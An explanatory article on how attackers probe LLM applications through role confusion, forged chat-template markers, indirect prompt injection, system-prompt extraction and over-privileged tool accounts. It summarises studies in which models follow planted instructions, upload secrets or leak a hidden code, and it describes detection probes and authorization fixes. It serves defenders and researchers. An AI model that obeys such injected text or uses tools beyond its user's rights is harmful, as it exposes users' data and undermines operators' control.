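# Privilege-discrepancy probing: how attackers learn what an LLM application can do and extract what it knows, and which designs limit this

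## What is privilege-discrepancy probing?

Privilege-discrepancy probing is a way to attack software built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This software mixes text from sources with very different authority, such as the company that built the product, the customer typing into it, and a stranger whose web page or email it loads. It also calls functions that have their own access rights. If the software treats those sources or rights inconsistently, an attacker can use the inconsistency to learn what the software can do and which data it can reach, and then extract that data.

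"Privilege-discrepancy probing" is not a standard term. Security researchers and standards bodies describe the same activity under several headings, including system prompt extraction, tool discovery and data leakage. There is a case for treating these together, because each step makes the next one easier. A list of an application's functions is of little use to an attacker unless one of them can fetch records the attacker has no right to see.

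### The parts of an LLM application

An LLM application consists of a model and its instructions, tools, data and surrounding code. The model takes in text (often images too) and produces text. It has no connection of its own to the company's database and, in most designs, keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding code has to supply whatever the model needs on each call.

That code sends the model a list of messages. Each message has a message role, a label for where the text came from. Providers differ in the names they use, but five roles cover most products:

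- system: standing rules from the model's provider or from the company that built the product
- developer: instructions from the company that built the product, where the provider keeps these apart from the system role
- user: whatever the person at the keyboard typed
- assistant: the model's own earlier replies
- tool: the output of a function that the model called

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model and the user normally does not see. It might specify the assistant's name and tone, which subjects to refuse, and business rules such as when a customer qualifies for a discount.

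A tool is a function that the model can call to fetch data or to act. The developer describes each tool to the model with a name, a sentence or two about its purpose, and a list of parameters with their types. The code sends this description, called the tool's schema, along with the messages. When the model's output requests a tool call and gives values for the parameters, the code runs the function and adds the result to the conversation as a tool message. The model then continues from there. The model chooses which function runs and with what values, so although it only reaches the database through the code, this is little different from direct access if the code runs every request unchecked. Developers usually call the system an agent when the model makes many such calls in a row with little human direction.

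Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. A retrieved passage has only the authority of its author, which may be none. Some applications pass these passages to the model as tool messages. Others paste them into the user message or even the system prompt, which can label a stranger's text as the user's or the developer's.

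Each database query a tool makes also runs under an account, which the database uses to grant or refuse access. This may be the user's own account, if the application passes the user's login along. Often it is a service account, which belongs to the application and stays the same for every user. Service accounts are simpler to build with, but they give the database no way to distinguish one customer's queries from another's.

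A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant on its website for signed-in customers. The assistant's system prompt sets out its job and the shop's rules on tone and refunds. The model has three tools.

| Tool | Parameters | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Order number | Returns the items, price, delivery address and status of an order |
| Refund | Order number, amount, reason | Returns money to the card that paid for the order |
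| Policy search | Search text | Returns passages from the shop's policy documents |

All three run under one service account that can read every customer's orders. On the shop's ordinary order page, a customer can see only their own orders.

### Trust gaps

A trust gap is a difference between the authority a source or user should have and the authority the application gives them. These gaps occur between message roles and between permissions.

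A gap between message roles concerns whose instructions count. The model receives all its messages as one sequence, separated by markers whose meaning it learned in training. Nothing in the model enforces this separation the way an operating system blocks one user's program from another user's files. In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models often gave a developer's system prompt no more weight than text from users and third parties. They proposed ranking system messages first, then user messages, then tool output, and trained a model to follow this ranking, now known as an instruction hierarchy. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction when it fits with the higher-ranked ones and ignore it when they conflict. Because the model learns the hierarchy only through training, it can fail to follow it. One such failure is role confusion,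 in which the model treats text as if it came from a different role than its label indicates.

The usual way to exploit a gap between roles is prompt injection, in which the model follows text from a low-authority source as an instruction. Direct injection comes from the user. Indirect injection comes from somebody who plants text in content that the model will later read, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket, and the user may never notice it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers both in its terminology report, NIST (2025). According to a summary by the trade publication MeriTalk, attackers exploit a lack of separation between the data and instruction channels. Since November 2025, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has also listed "triggered" injection, which lies dormant until a user action or event sets it off. This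 category describes when the injection takes effect, and the text still has to arrive by one of the other two routes.

A gap between permissions arises when a tool and the person asking have different access rights and the application uses the tool's. MITRE notes that an organisation may configure an agent with tools and data sources that its users cannot reach directly, and that an attacker can reach them through the agent. Such an agent is a confused deputy, an old computer security term for a program that uses its own authority to do for someone what that person is not permitted to do.

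Many attacks use both of these problems, but either can exist alone. If a model never mistakes a user's text for a developer's but its tools run under an account with wide access, a user can still openly ask for somebody else's record without breaking any rule about roles. If every tool instead has exactly the user's own rights but the model follows instructions planted in the text it reads, an instruction hidden in an email can no longer reach other people's records, but it can still make the agent forward the user's own mail to a stranger. Better training on the instruction hierarchy therefore doesn't fix an over-privileged account. Tighter account permissions limit the damage a planted instruction can do, but they don't make the model less likely to follow it.

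### From a gap to the data

An attacker who starts with no inside knowledge has to find a gap before using it. Security researchers call this stage reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a system to plan an attack on it. *Survey and Taxonomy of Adversarial Reconnaissance Techniques* (Roy, Sharmin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes external reconnaissance, done from outside the target's network, from internal reconnaissance, done after a break-in. External reconnaissance yields less detail, but the defender is less likely to notice it. Internal reconnaissance can take a long time. Before the attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015, the intruders studied the network from inside for six months.

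An LLM application does not fit this division well. A customer who chats with a shop's assistant has not broken into anything, but the assistant runs inside the shop's systems, and the model's input includes schemas for some internal functions. The customer may therefore get roughly the detail that internal reconnaissance would provide while outwardly behaving like any other customer.

An attacker usually starts by noticing a gap, for instance when the application responds differently to the same request sent by another route. The attacker infers from such differences which actions the application can take, which data it can read and under whose rights. The next step is knowledge extraction, in which the attacker uses these findings to rebuild the documents or records behind the application from its answers. Attackers sometimes skip steps. For example, one who correctly guesses that a support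 assistant can look up orders doesn't need to map its tools first. The attacker also doesn't have to be the user, because an attacker can make requests through injected text.

Noticing and inferring both rely on oracles. In security, an oracle is any observable response that varies in a way that reveals information it was not meant to reveal. A standard example is a login page that shows one error message for an unknown username and another for a wrong password. Anyone can find out which accounts exist by trying names and comparing the messages, without logging in. An LLM application has many more outputs that can vary in this way, including the wording of a refusal, the delay before a reply and the text of a tool error that the code passes through.

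### How MITRE ATLAS divides the matter

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, arranges ATLAS by tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker is after at a given point, and a technique is a way of getting it. The release numbered 2026.07 has sixteen tactics, one more than in September 2025, and privilege-discrepancy probing falls across several of them. These are the entries that matter most:

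| ATLAS technique | Tactic | Added | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover LLM System Information | Discovery | March 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration | Discovery | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| Data from AI Services | Collection | September 2025 | Demonstrated |
| LLM Data Leakage | Exfiltration | October 2023 | Demonstrated |
| Extract LLM System Prompt | Exfiltration | October 2023 | Feasible |
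| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement | October 2023 | Demonstrated |

In ATLAS, questioning the application itself belongs to Discovery, the tactic in which an attacker tries to understand the environment from a foothold inside it. The separate Reconnaissance tactic mostly covers research in published papers, company blogs and code repositories, which doesn't require touching the application.

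MITRE's *Discover LLM System Information* covers developers' instructions to the model, which an attacker may find in a configuration file or draw out in conversation. Its three subdivisions are the system prompt, special characters, and keywords. The special characters are those an application uses as separators, for example between retrieved documents and the user's question. An attacker who knows them can make planted text look like part of the application's own structure. The keywords are those with a special meaning to the model, such as function names, and they help an attacker trigger function calls.

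MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* covers how attackers learn what an agent is connected to. The attacker may get into a configuration dashboard, or may simply ask the agent which tools it has. The Embedded Knowledge subdivision covers the data sources the agent can reach, which can include customer data, internal policies and credentials. Tool Definitions covers the list of tools. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* explains that this list reveals what the attacker could do through the agent, and may also reveal a way to send data out, such as an email tool. An attacker with several agents to choose from can use the list to pick the most rewarding one. Activation Triggers covers the events that start an agent, such as an incoming message. In March 2026 MITRE added Call Chains, which covers paths through an agent's code that lead from a user's input or the model's output to a point where the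 machine executes commands.

Attackers sometimes don't need to probe. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* covers configuration files that are already publicly accessible, and a single file may contain the system prompt, tools and credentials.

MITRE's *Extract LLM System Prompt* overlaps with the system prompt subdivision of Discover LLM System Information. Both cover the same act, but under Discovery the attacker wants to learn the application's capabilities and get around its guardrails, while under Exfiltration the goal is to steal the prompt itself as valuable intellectual property. The two entries also have different evidence labels, which MITRE introduced in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) uses "Feasible" for a technique that has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" for the next level up, and "Realized", the highest label, for techniques that real attackers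 have used. The same release labels system prompt theft Feasible in one entry and Demonstrated in the other. This is probably a record-keeping oversight, since the Exfiltration entry is much older.

None of the six techniques in the table is labeled Realized, although direct prompt injection and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation both are. In the latter, an attacker gets data out through one of the agent's own tools, which seems hard to do without some idea of which tools the agent has. The lower labels for discovery may therefore reflect what incident reports record more than what attackers do.

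Other organisations classify these attacks differently. NIST defines *prompt extraction* as an attack on the system prompt "or other information in the context" that an application would normally hide from the user. The context is everything in the model's input, so the definition covers tool schemas and retrieved documents, which ATLAS treats under other headings. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, has a threat model that follows ATLAS, but OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)* places the use of prompts to list tools under an ATLAS technique for access to a model's programming interface, not under Discover AI Agent Configuration. It lists no specific mitigation and rates the remaining risk as low. The terms may change again soon, because NIST (2026) published a draft successor to its terminology report on 9 November. The draft has a new index of attacks on agents and is open for comment until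 18 December.

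## Why do models mistake who is speaking?

A model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. The labels that mark who wrote each part are also tokens.

### How a chat template marks each speaker

The rules for joining the messages make up the model's chat template. For each message, the template writes an opening marker, the name of the role, the text, and a closing marker. The markers are special tokens, each with a reserved number that only the template is supposed to be able to produce. If a customer types the same characters, the tokenizer (the program that turns text into numbers) should break them into ordinary pieces, as it would any unusual word. The model then receives different numbers, even though the characters look the same to a person reading the log.

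This gives the model a reliable way to identify each speaker. From any point in the sequence, it can look back to the latest special token that opens a message and read the role name that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proved that a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) needs only two layers to do this correctly on every conversation up to a fixed length, even when the text contains forged markers. Current models have dozens of layers, so the task isn't too hard for them.

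The method depends on the tokenizer never turning typed text into the reserved numbers, but many tokenizers do. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) audited 256 popular open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Under default settings, all 256 tokenizers turned typed markers into real special tokens. The usual fix is a setting that splits special tokens found in text, but 56.6% of the tokenizers remained open to forgery with it switched on. The setting covers only the tokens that a model's publisher has declared special, and publishers often leave out the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning.

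In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much a real special token adds to a forgery. They planted a forged message in a tool result in two forms with identical characters, one using the reserved numbers and the other using ordinary pieces. Using ordinary pieces lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four open-weight model families. The drop was only 8 points on the fourth, Qwen3-8B, which could still recognise the forged turn from its text by reasoning. When the reasoning was suppressed, the drop grew to 50 points.

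The benefit of removing special tokens also depends on the rest of the prompt. When the system prompt only stated the task, Yang and colleagues found that a forged user turn succeeded 99.9% of the time with real special tokens, 92.8% without them, and 93.0% with misspelled markers. The special tokens mattered far more when they added a sentence telling the model to treat the user message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the tokens then cut the forged turn's success from 98.3% to 50.0%. Operators should therefore fix their tokenizers, but half of the forgeries on that model still worked with ordinary text alone.

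Models probably learn this mistake in training. In ordinary conversations, user messages have a recognizable style, tool results look like data, and the system prompt comes first. A model that guesses the speaker from style, position or nearby formatting is right almost every time, so training does little to teach it the reliable method. The guesses fail when somebody writes text to exploit them.

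### The ranking a model should apply

Knowing the speaker matters because of the instruction hierarchy. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, write it as a strict order:

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

The symbol ≻ means "outranks", and "history" means the earlier turns of the conversation. Some developers use other levels. OpenAI, for example, trained its gpt-oss models to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages.

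Let I(C) be the set of all instructions in the model's input C, and ℓ(i) the level of the message that instruction i came from. The instructions that the model should follow are then:

A(C) = I(C) minus every i for which some j in I(C) conflicts with i and ℓ(j) ≻ ℓ(i)

The formula discards an instruction when a higher-ranked one conflicts with it. If two conflicting instructions have equal rank, it keeps both, so it doesn't settle every case.

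Deciding what counts as an instruction can also be hard. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email from someone asking when a company will release its next model. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the email is only data. If the user asks the assistant to answer new emails, the same text becomes a request for project details, which may conflict with a confidentiality rule in the system prompt. A filter that looks for commands would not flag it.

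To find out where models go wrong, they took test items in which a user message conflicts with an earlier system instruction, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two. A judge model then read the reasoning behind each failed response and looked for the first step that broke:

- Identification: the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- Resolution: the reasoning finds the instructions but picks the wrong winner, sometimes because it attributes one to the wrong source.
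- Realization: the reasoning reaches the right decision, but the response violates it anyway.

Models generally failed more often when the two instructions were farther apart, and the type of failure varied by model. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed at resolution when the instructions were adjacent and increasingly at identification as they moved apart. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on safety items were mostly realization failures. In one item, its reasoning included the rule that the response must not contain a secret code, but it then rewrote the system instructions as pseudocode that contained the secret code. Role confusion explains only some of these failures, since a model can identify every speaker correctly and still break the hierarchy. The proportions are approximate because written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes.

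The proposed repairs rely on the fact that models can often detect conflicting instructions even when they fail to follow the right one. When a system prompt required English and a user later asked for French, Gemma-4-31B-IT kept to English in 61.7% of cases after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. The same model almost always answered correctly when asked directly whether the messages conflicted. Kariyappa and Suh therefore had models check themselves. An input monitor runs a second copy of the model alongside the first to look for conflicts, and restarts the response with a warning if it finds one. An output monitor reviews the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

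The output monitor cut violations of formatting rules by 81 to 99% across three models, but increased the median response time by 48%. The input monitor increased it by 17%. Both were less effective against an attacker who revised each attempt after seeing the model's response. Against this attacker, the best result on GPT-5.3 was the input monitor's 45% cut in successful attacks. The input monitor had flagged almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, so the weak point was how the model responded to the warning.

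### What the hierarchy benchmarks show

Several benchmarks measure how often models follow the hierarchy. IHEval covers system messages, user messages, history and tool output, and ManyIH uses tags in the prompt to mark up to twelve levels of priority. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes XIH-Bench, which covers six languages and includes conflicts between instructions in different languages.

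*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) is the most useful study for judging attacks through tools. The researchers, who work for the AI security vendor HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios. In one track, a user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In the other, a tool result contains an instruction the user never gave. A model passes if it follows the higher-ranked requirement, whether or not it finishes the rest of the task.

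Models passed 84.6% of the system-against-user conflicts on average, but only 69.6% of the user-against-tool conflicts. Doing well on one type doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. Grok 4.20 passed 92.7% of the first type and 61.2% of the second, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed 93.1% and 100%. Models passed more than 96% of the control scenarios, which contain no conflict, so general incompetence doesn't explain the failures.

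The averages also hide large differences between kinds of instruction. When injected text conflicted with their instructions, models followed restrictions on disclosing information 80.3% of the time, but requirements on format and language only 49.8% of the time. One possible reason is that safety training covers attempts to steal data much better than it covers a web page that asks for an answer in another language. Models may have learned to recognise familiar attacks, but not the general rule that they shouldn't follow instructions in tool results.

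Formatting also affected compliance, which fell from 75.4% to 69.6% when McCauley and colleagues surrounded the injected instruction with text resembling a boundary between messages. It fell to 64.0% in the most elaborate version, which also acknowledged the legitimate content and asked the model to pause its task. Some models showed the opposite effect, including Grok 4.20, which resisted the elaborate version much better than the plain one.

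These scores can't show which cue misled a model, because a system prompt differs from a tool result in position, role and wording. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) separated the three by sending the same instructions in different places and under different roles to 14 open-weight models. When one message contained two conflicting instructions, models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23 and 63%.

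The system role gave little protection. When instructions conflicted in tasks about choosing a tool or writing a file, models followed a policy at the start of the conversation less often when it was a real system message than when it was a user message that described itself as the operator's policy. The gap was 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared in every model, with or without step-by-step reasoning. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions flagged or hedged the conflict.

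A model that fails to follow a role may still be tracking it. When the user and the system prompt conflict, Llama-3.1-8B usually follows the user. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026) could tell from the model's internal activity which one it would follow. By altering that activity, they raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%, though only on four conflicts in one model. To test for role confusion itself, researchers need to measure which role the model assigns to a piece of text.

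### Reading the role from inside the model

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built such a measure, the role probe, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. To train theirs, they wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Since only the tags differed, the probe could only learn the effect of the tags. In real conversations, user text has both a user tag and a user's style, so a probe trained on them could learn either.

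For each token t, the model computes a list of numbers h_t, known as its hidden state. The probe turns this into a probability for each role. The probability for reasoning is the token's CoTness:

CoTness(t) = P(CoT | h_t)

Userness, Toolness and the rest are defined the same way. A CoTness of 85% means that the probe assigns an 85% probability to the token being part of the model's own reasoning.

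The first test used one conversation about growing tomatoes, on gpt-oss-20b. With the correct tags, the reasoning passages had an average CoTness of 85%, against 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's replies. Ye and colleagues then removed all the tags, and the reasoning passages still averaged 83%. Finally, they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, which should have made all of it the user's text, but the reasoning passages averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. The probe had learned from tags alone, yet it responded to style, which suggests that the model represents tags and style with much the same internal signal.

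Because the first test used only one conversation, they repeated it with 200 conversations and four models, this time putting user-style text under tool tags. The text's Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and its Toolness never went above 20%. The same mismatch between style and source occurs in an indirect injection, where a command written in a user's style arrives inside a web page.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether these readings predict successful attacks. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. They kept the command the same but introduced it with 212 different templates, for example by stating that the user had written it. They then grouped 1,000 attempts by the command's average Userness. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest group and 70% in the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between.

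The template could have affected both the userness reading and the attack's success by some other route. Userness still predicted success after controlling for the role that the template claimed, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A second experiment supports a causal link. Models answered 61% of harmful requests when the user message contained forged reasoning, but only 10% when the same argument was reworded to remove the style of the model's reasoning. Absurd arguments in the right style did about as well as plausible ones, so the models seem to have accepted the forgery as their own conclusion without checking it.

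Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work for a security vendor, report some independent support for role confusion in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They tried an adapted role probe on two newer open-weight models. The probe ranked a random successful attack above a random harmless input 82% and 80% of the time, where 50% is chance. For unsuccessful attacks, the figures were 63% and 76%. Role confusion predicts that successful attacks would score higher. However, a method that measured how far the model's attention had moved away from the user's request did better on successful attacks (95% and 89%), so role confusion is probably only part of the explanation.

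### Role spoofing

An attacker can imitate the structure of a conversation as well as the style of a speaker. Edelman and colleagues call attacks that impersonate the user "role spoofing". In their version, text inside a tool result imitates the end of that result and then a new message from the user. The tokenizer correctly encodes the forged markers as ordinary text, so the model has all the information needed to distinguish them from real ones.

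They tested this in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent uses tools while an attacker plants tasks in what it reads. The usual measure is the share of planted tasks that the agent carries out. Some of these tasks are plainly malicious, and a model might refuse them whoever asked, so a low share can reflect caution about the task even if the model cannot recognise the speaker. To separate the two, they also had the real user ask for the same tasks, and divided the rate at which the agent carried them out for the attacker by the rate for the user. A result near 100% on this injection-to-control ratio means that the model obeys the attacker about as often as the real user.

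| Model | Forged user asks | Real user asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% |

The results for Claude Opus 5 show why the ratio is the right measure of role confusion. The model carried out fewer than a third of the planted tasks, but it did no more for the real user, so the low rate doesn't show that it resisted planted instructions in particular. (The ratio's excess over 100% is within the margin of error.) A company estimating its losses would still want the raw rate, because a refused task does no damage, whatever the reason for the refusal.

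The test assumed, in the attacker's favor, that the attacker's text reached the model without escaping. Escaping replaces characters such as quotation marks and line breaks with codes, so that text inside a field can't pass for the field's end. AgentDojo normally does this. With its default format restored, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, but the attack did not succeed on Claude Opus 5. Escaping helps, but an application can't rely on it, because with escaped text in JSON, another common format, the ratios were 82.6% and 83.6%.

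Edelman and colleagues also asked models directly whether a given snippet came from a tool. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than forged markers did. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost always correctly identified the source despite misleading content, but forged markers fooled it. The results changed with the wording of the question, so the ranking of models may not be reliable, but different models seem to rely on different cues.

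A toy experiment suggests how this comes about. Researchers trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations in which users and tools drew their words from different distributions. After the equivalent of ordinary chat training, the model identified speakers almost perfectly on clean data and ignored forged markers. But it relied on content, so it mistook a tool message full of user-like words for a user's. The researchers then trained it on examples of that attack with the correct responses. The model learned to resist misleading content by relying on structure instead, which made it vulnerable to forged markers. An attack that combined user-like words with forged markers worked both before and after this training.

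The training data could not have prevented this, because after the first stage it contained no forged markers, and "trust any marker" and "trust only special tokens" gave the same answer on every example. The same thing happened, less neatly, in a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, which began with 0% accuracy against both kinds of attack. Training against misleading content raised its accuracy to 100% on new attacks of that kind, but left it at 0% against forgeries of its own markers and 36% against other forged markers. Training against forged markers raised its accuracy to 100% on forgeries but left it at 0% on misleading content. Training on both would presumably fix both, but a developer could not be sure that no third cue remained.

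### A detector that compares roles

The server applies the chat template, so it has the true role of every message. Edelman and colleagues use this to detect spoofing. Their probe estimates, for each token in a tool result, whether the model is treating it as tool output. The detector flags the result if any token's score too strongly suggests that the model is treating it as something else. Asking the model who wrote a passage also worked well until the attacker added an instruction telling the model to lie about it. Detection by asking then fell from 100% to zero on Gemma 4 31B and to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B, while the probe still caught every case.

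The probe needs no examples of attacks. It worked best after training on whole conversations filled with random tokens, so it could not rely on style or meaning. It also beat probes built like those of Ye and colleagues, which were trained only on single messages.

On the test data for both models, the probe caught more than 99% of the attacks with no false alarms. The clean data came from 2,156 runs and conversations, so the result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in 700, which could be a nuisance for an agent that reads thousands of documents a day. The attack cases also excluded injections that had failed to fool the model in eight tries. This is reasonable for a detector of role confusion, but the 99% doesn't describe all injections. The probe can't detect an attack that persuades the model without impersonating anyone, and only someone with access to the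 model's internal activity can run it.

### Newer models

The newest model in the AgentDojo comparison, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), had a much higher ratio than Claude Opus 4.8, so newer didn't mean safer there. Developers still report progress on prompt injection overall. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 described a clear improvement over Sonnet 4.6, and *Claude Fable 5*, the company's June 2026 system card, reports that the related Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injection but did worse when attacks came through tools and outside content, much like the models in IH-Benchmark.

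None of these results isolates role confusion. In AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the forged user about two-thirds as often as the real one. In a simpler test, where the planted tasks were mostly ordinary errands, it followed the forged user in 98.8% of cases. Models could score better against known injections by learning to recognise common attacks, so better scores don't show that a model can identify the speaker.

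### What an attacker gains

An attacker who has only a chat window can't run a probe, but can send the same request in several forms and compare the responses. If the request fails as a plain question but succeeds when it looks like a system message or a tool result, the attacker has learned which cues carry authority in this application. This helps in planning an indirect attack, where there may be only one chance to plant the text. It is weaker evidence of why the request succeeded. The model may have mistaken the speaker, or it may have identified the speaker correctly and complied anyway. A single success could also be chance.

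The model's mistake doesn't change anyone's permissions. Suppose a customer of the online shop convinces the support assistant that a forged message came from the shop and authorises it to look up another customer's order. The lookup still runs under the same service account. If the shop's code checks that each order belongs to the signed-in customer, the lookup fails however convincing the forgery was. If the code doesn't check, the forgery only has to get the model to disregard whatever rule the system prompt contains.

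## When does a tool have more authority than the person using it?

A tool has more authority than its user when it runs under an account with more access than the user has. An agent that calls such a tool for that user can become a confused deputy.

### Hardy's compiler

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a 1970s incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable form. The compiler recorded statistics on which language features people used in a file in its own directory, SYSX. Tymshare had therefore given it permission to write any file in that directory, which also held the billing records.

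Customers running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy argues that the code that wrote the debugging output became wrong only when the compiler received the extra permission. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Checking file names would have been a poor fix, since customers sometimes had good reason to write to other directories and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one in SYSX. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

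Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

### The formal condition

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns Hardy's story into a definition. Let a privilege (o, r) be the right to carry out operation o on resource r, and let Priv(p) be the set of privileges that p has. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

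1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U), so the user lacks the privilege
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D), so the deputy has it
3. U sends D a request
4. as a consequence of that request, D carries out o on r

At Tymshare, o was writing and r was the billing file. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar condition for agents. In its example, an employee without access to the human resources database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access and runs the query.

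Gallo defines Priv(U) to include whatever the user is entitled to cause, even if somebody else has to carry it out. Otherwise the definition would cover a lot of ordinary business, such as the online shop's refund tool, which moves money out of the shop's account at a customer's request when the customer can't do so directly. The customer's privileges therefore include a refund that the shop's rules allow, but not a refund on a stranger's order. The definition only works if someone has written down what each user may cause, and many applications have this only as a few sentences in a system prompt.

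In an indirect injection, the person directing the tool is whoever planted the text. Even an agent with exactly its user's rights can therefore be a confused deputy, using those rights on behalf of a stranger who lacks them.

Siu and colleagues distinguish this from capability misuse, where an agent has permission for an action that doesn't serve the task. Their example is a cooking assistant that looks through the user's medical records when asked for recipes. The user may be allowed to see those records, so a permission check wouldn't stop the assistant.

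### Why LLM applications have the same problem

Like the compiler, an agent acts for its user using authority that someone else granted, but it also reads text written by strangers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a request may arrive inside a document or a tool's response, and that the agent's decision about that request is probabilistic.

The simplest source of excess authority is a shared account. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an agent's builder can connect a tool with their own login. Microsoft warns that the agent then uses the builder's credentials for everyone who talks to it, which can expose data to people who shouldn't see it. In a February 2026 guide to agent security, Microsoft lists this practice as a privilege escalation risk and recommends restricting it.

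Servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting applications to tools, often create the same situation. An MCP server holds the credentials for a database or an outside service and runs tool calls on the application's behalf, so the database or service receives only the server's identity. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers and classed 46.4% as insecure. Some of these never checked authorization, and others checked it once and reused the result for later calls from any caller. Popular projects were no more secure. However, the figure describes published code and may include servers that only their owners can reach, where trusting every caller does little harm.

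In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 servers live on the internet. Of these, 40.55% required no authentication, 29.00% accepted a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth, a standard through which users sign in and grant an application limited access. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone who connected query a company's customer database, which held more than 5,000 records of names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses.

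Better authentication solves only part of this problem. A key shared across a company doesn't identify the employee making a request. Even a token tied to one holder proves only that the holder may use it. As Gallo argues, it doesn't show that the authority came from the request that caused the call. An agent with several broad tokens can use one person's access to serve another person's request.

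The remaining problem is that the model writes the tool's arguments. In ordinary software, a programmer decides which record a page will request, and an attacker has to change the code or forge a request to get another one. An agent's arguments depend on everything in the model's input, including text from an attacker. Developers often try to control this with written instructions to the model. The retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer service agents, requires the model to identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, and to refuse requests about anyone else. If a shop relied on such a policy alone, the model would be responsible for access control.

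### One order lookup

Suppose a customer signs in to the online shop and asks the support assistant about order 5521, which belongs to somebody else.

| Component | Identity it sees | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The signed-in customer | That the customer has signed in |
| Model | Whatever the messages contain about the customer | Nothing it can enforce |
| Order lookup tool | None, only an order number written by the model | That the number has the right format |
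| Database | The service account | That this account may read orders |

The website has identified the customer and passes the message on. The model selects the order lookup tool and writes 5521 as the argument. The tool's code checks that 5521 is a well-formed order number and queries the database. The database accepts the service account, which can read every order, and returns a stranger's name and address. The model includes them in its reply.

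Every check in the table passed, but none of them verified that this customer owns this order, as the shop's ordinary order page does. The ownership check belongs in the tool's code, between the model's output and the database. That code should take the customer's identity from the website's login session and return the order only if the owner matches. Adding a customer number to the tool's parameters would not help, because the model would supply that number too, and the code would be comparing two values from the same unreliable source.

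If the system prompt forbids such lookups, an attacker can get past the rule with role confusion or a plausible excuse.

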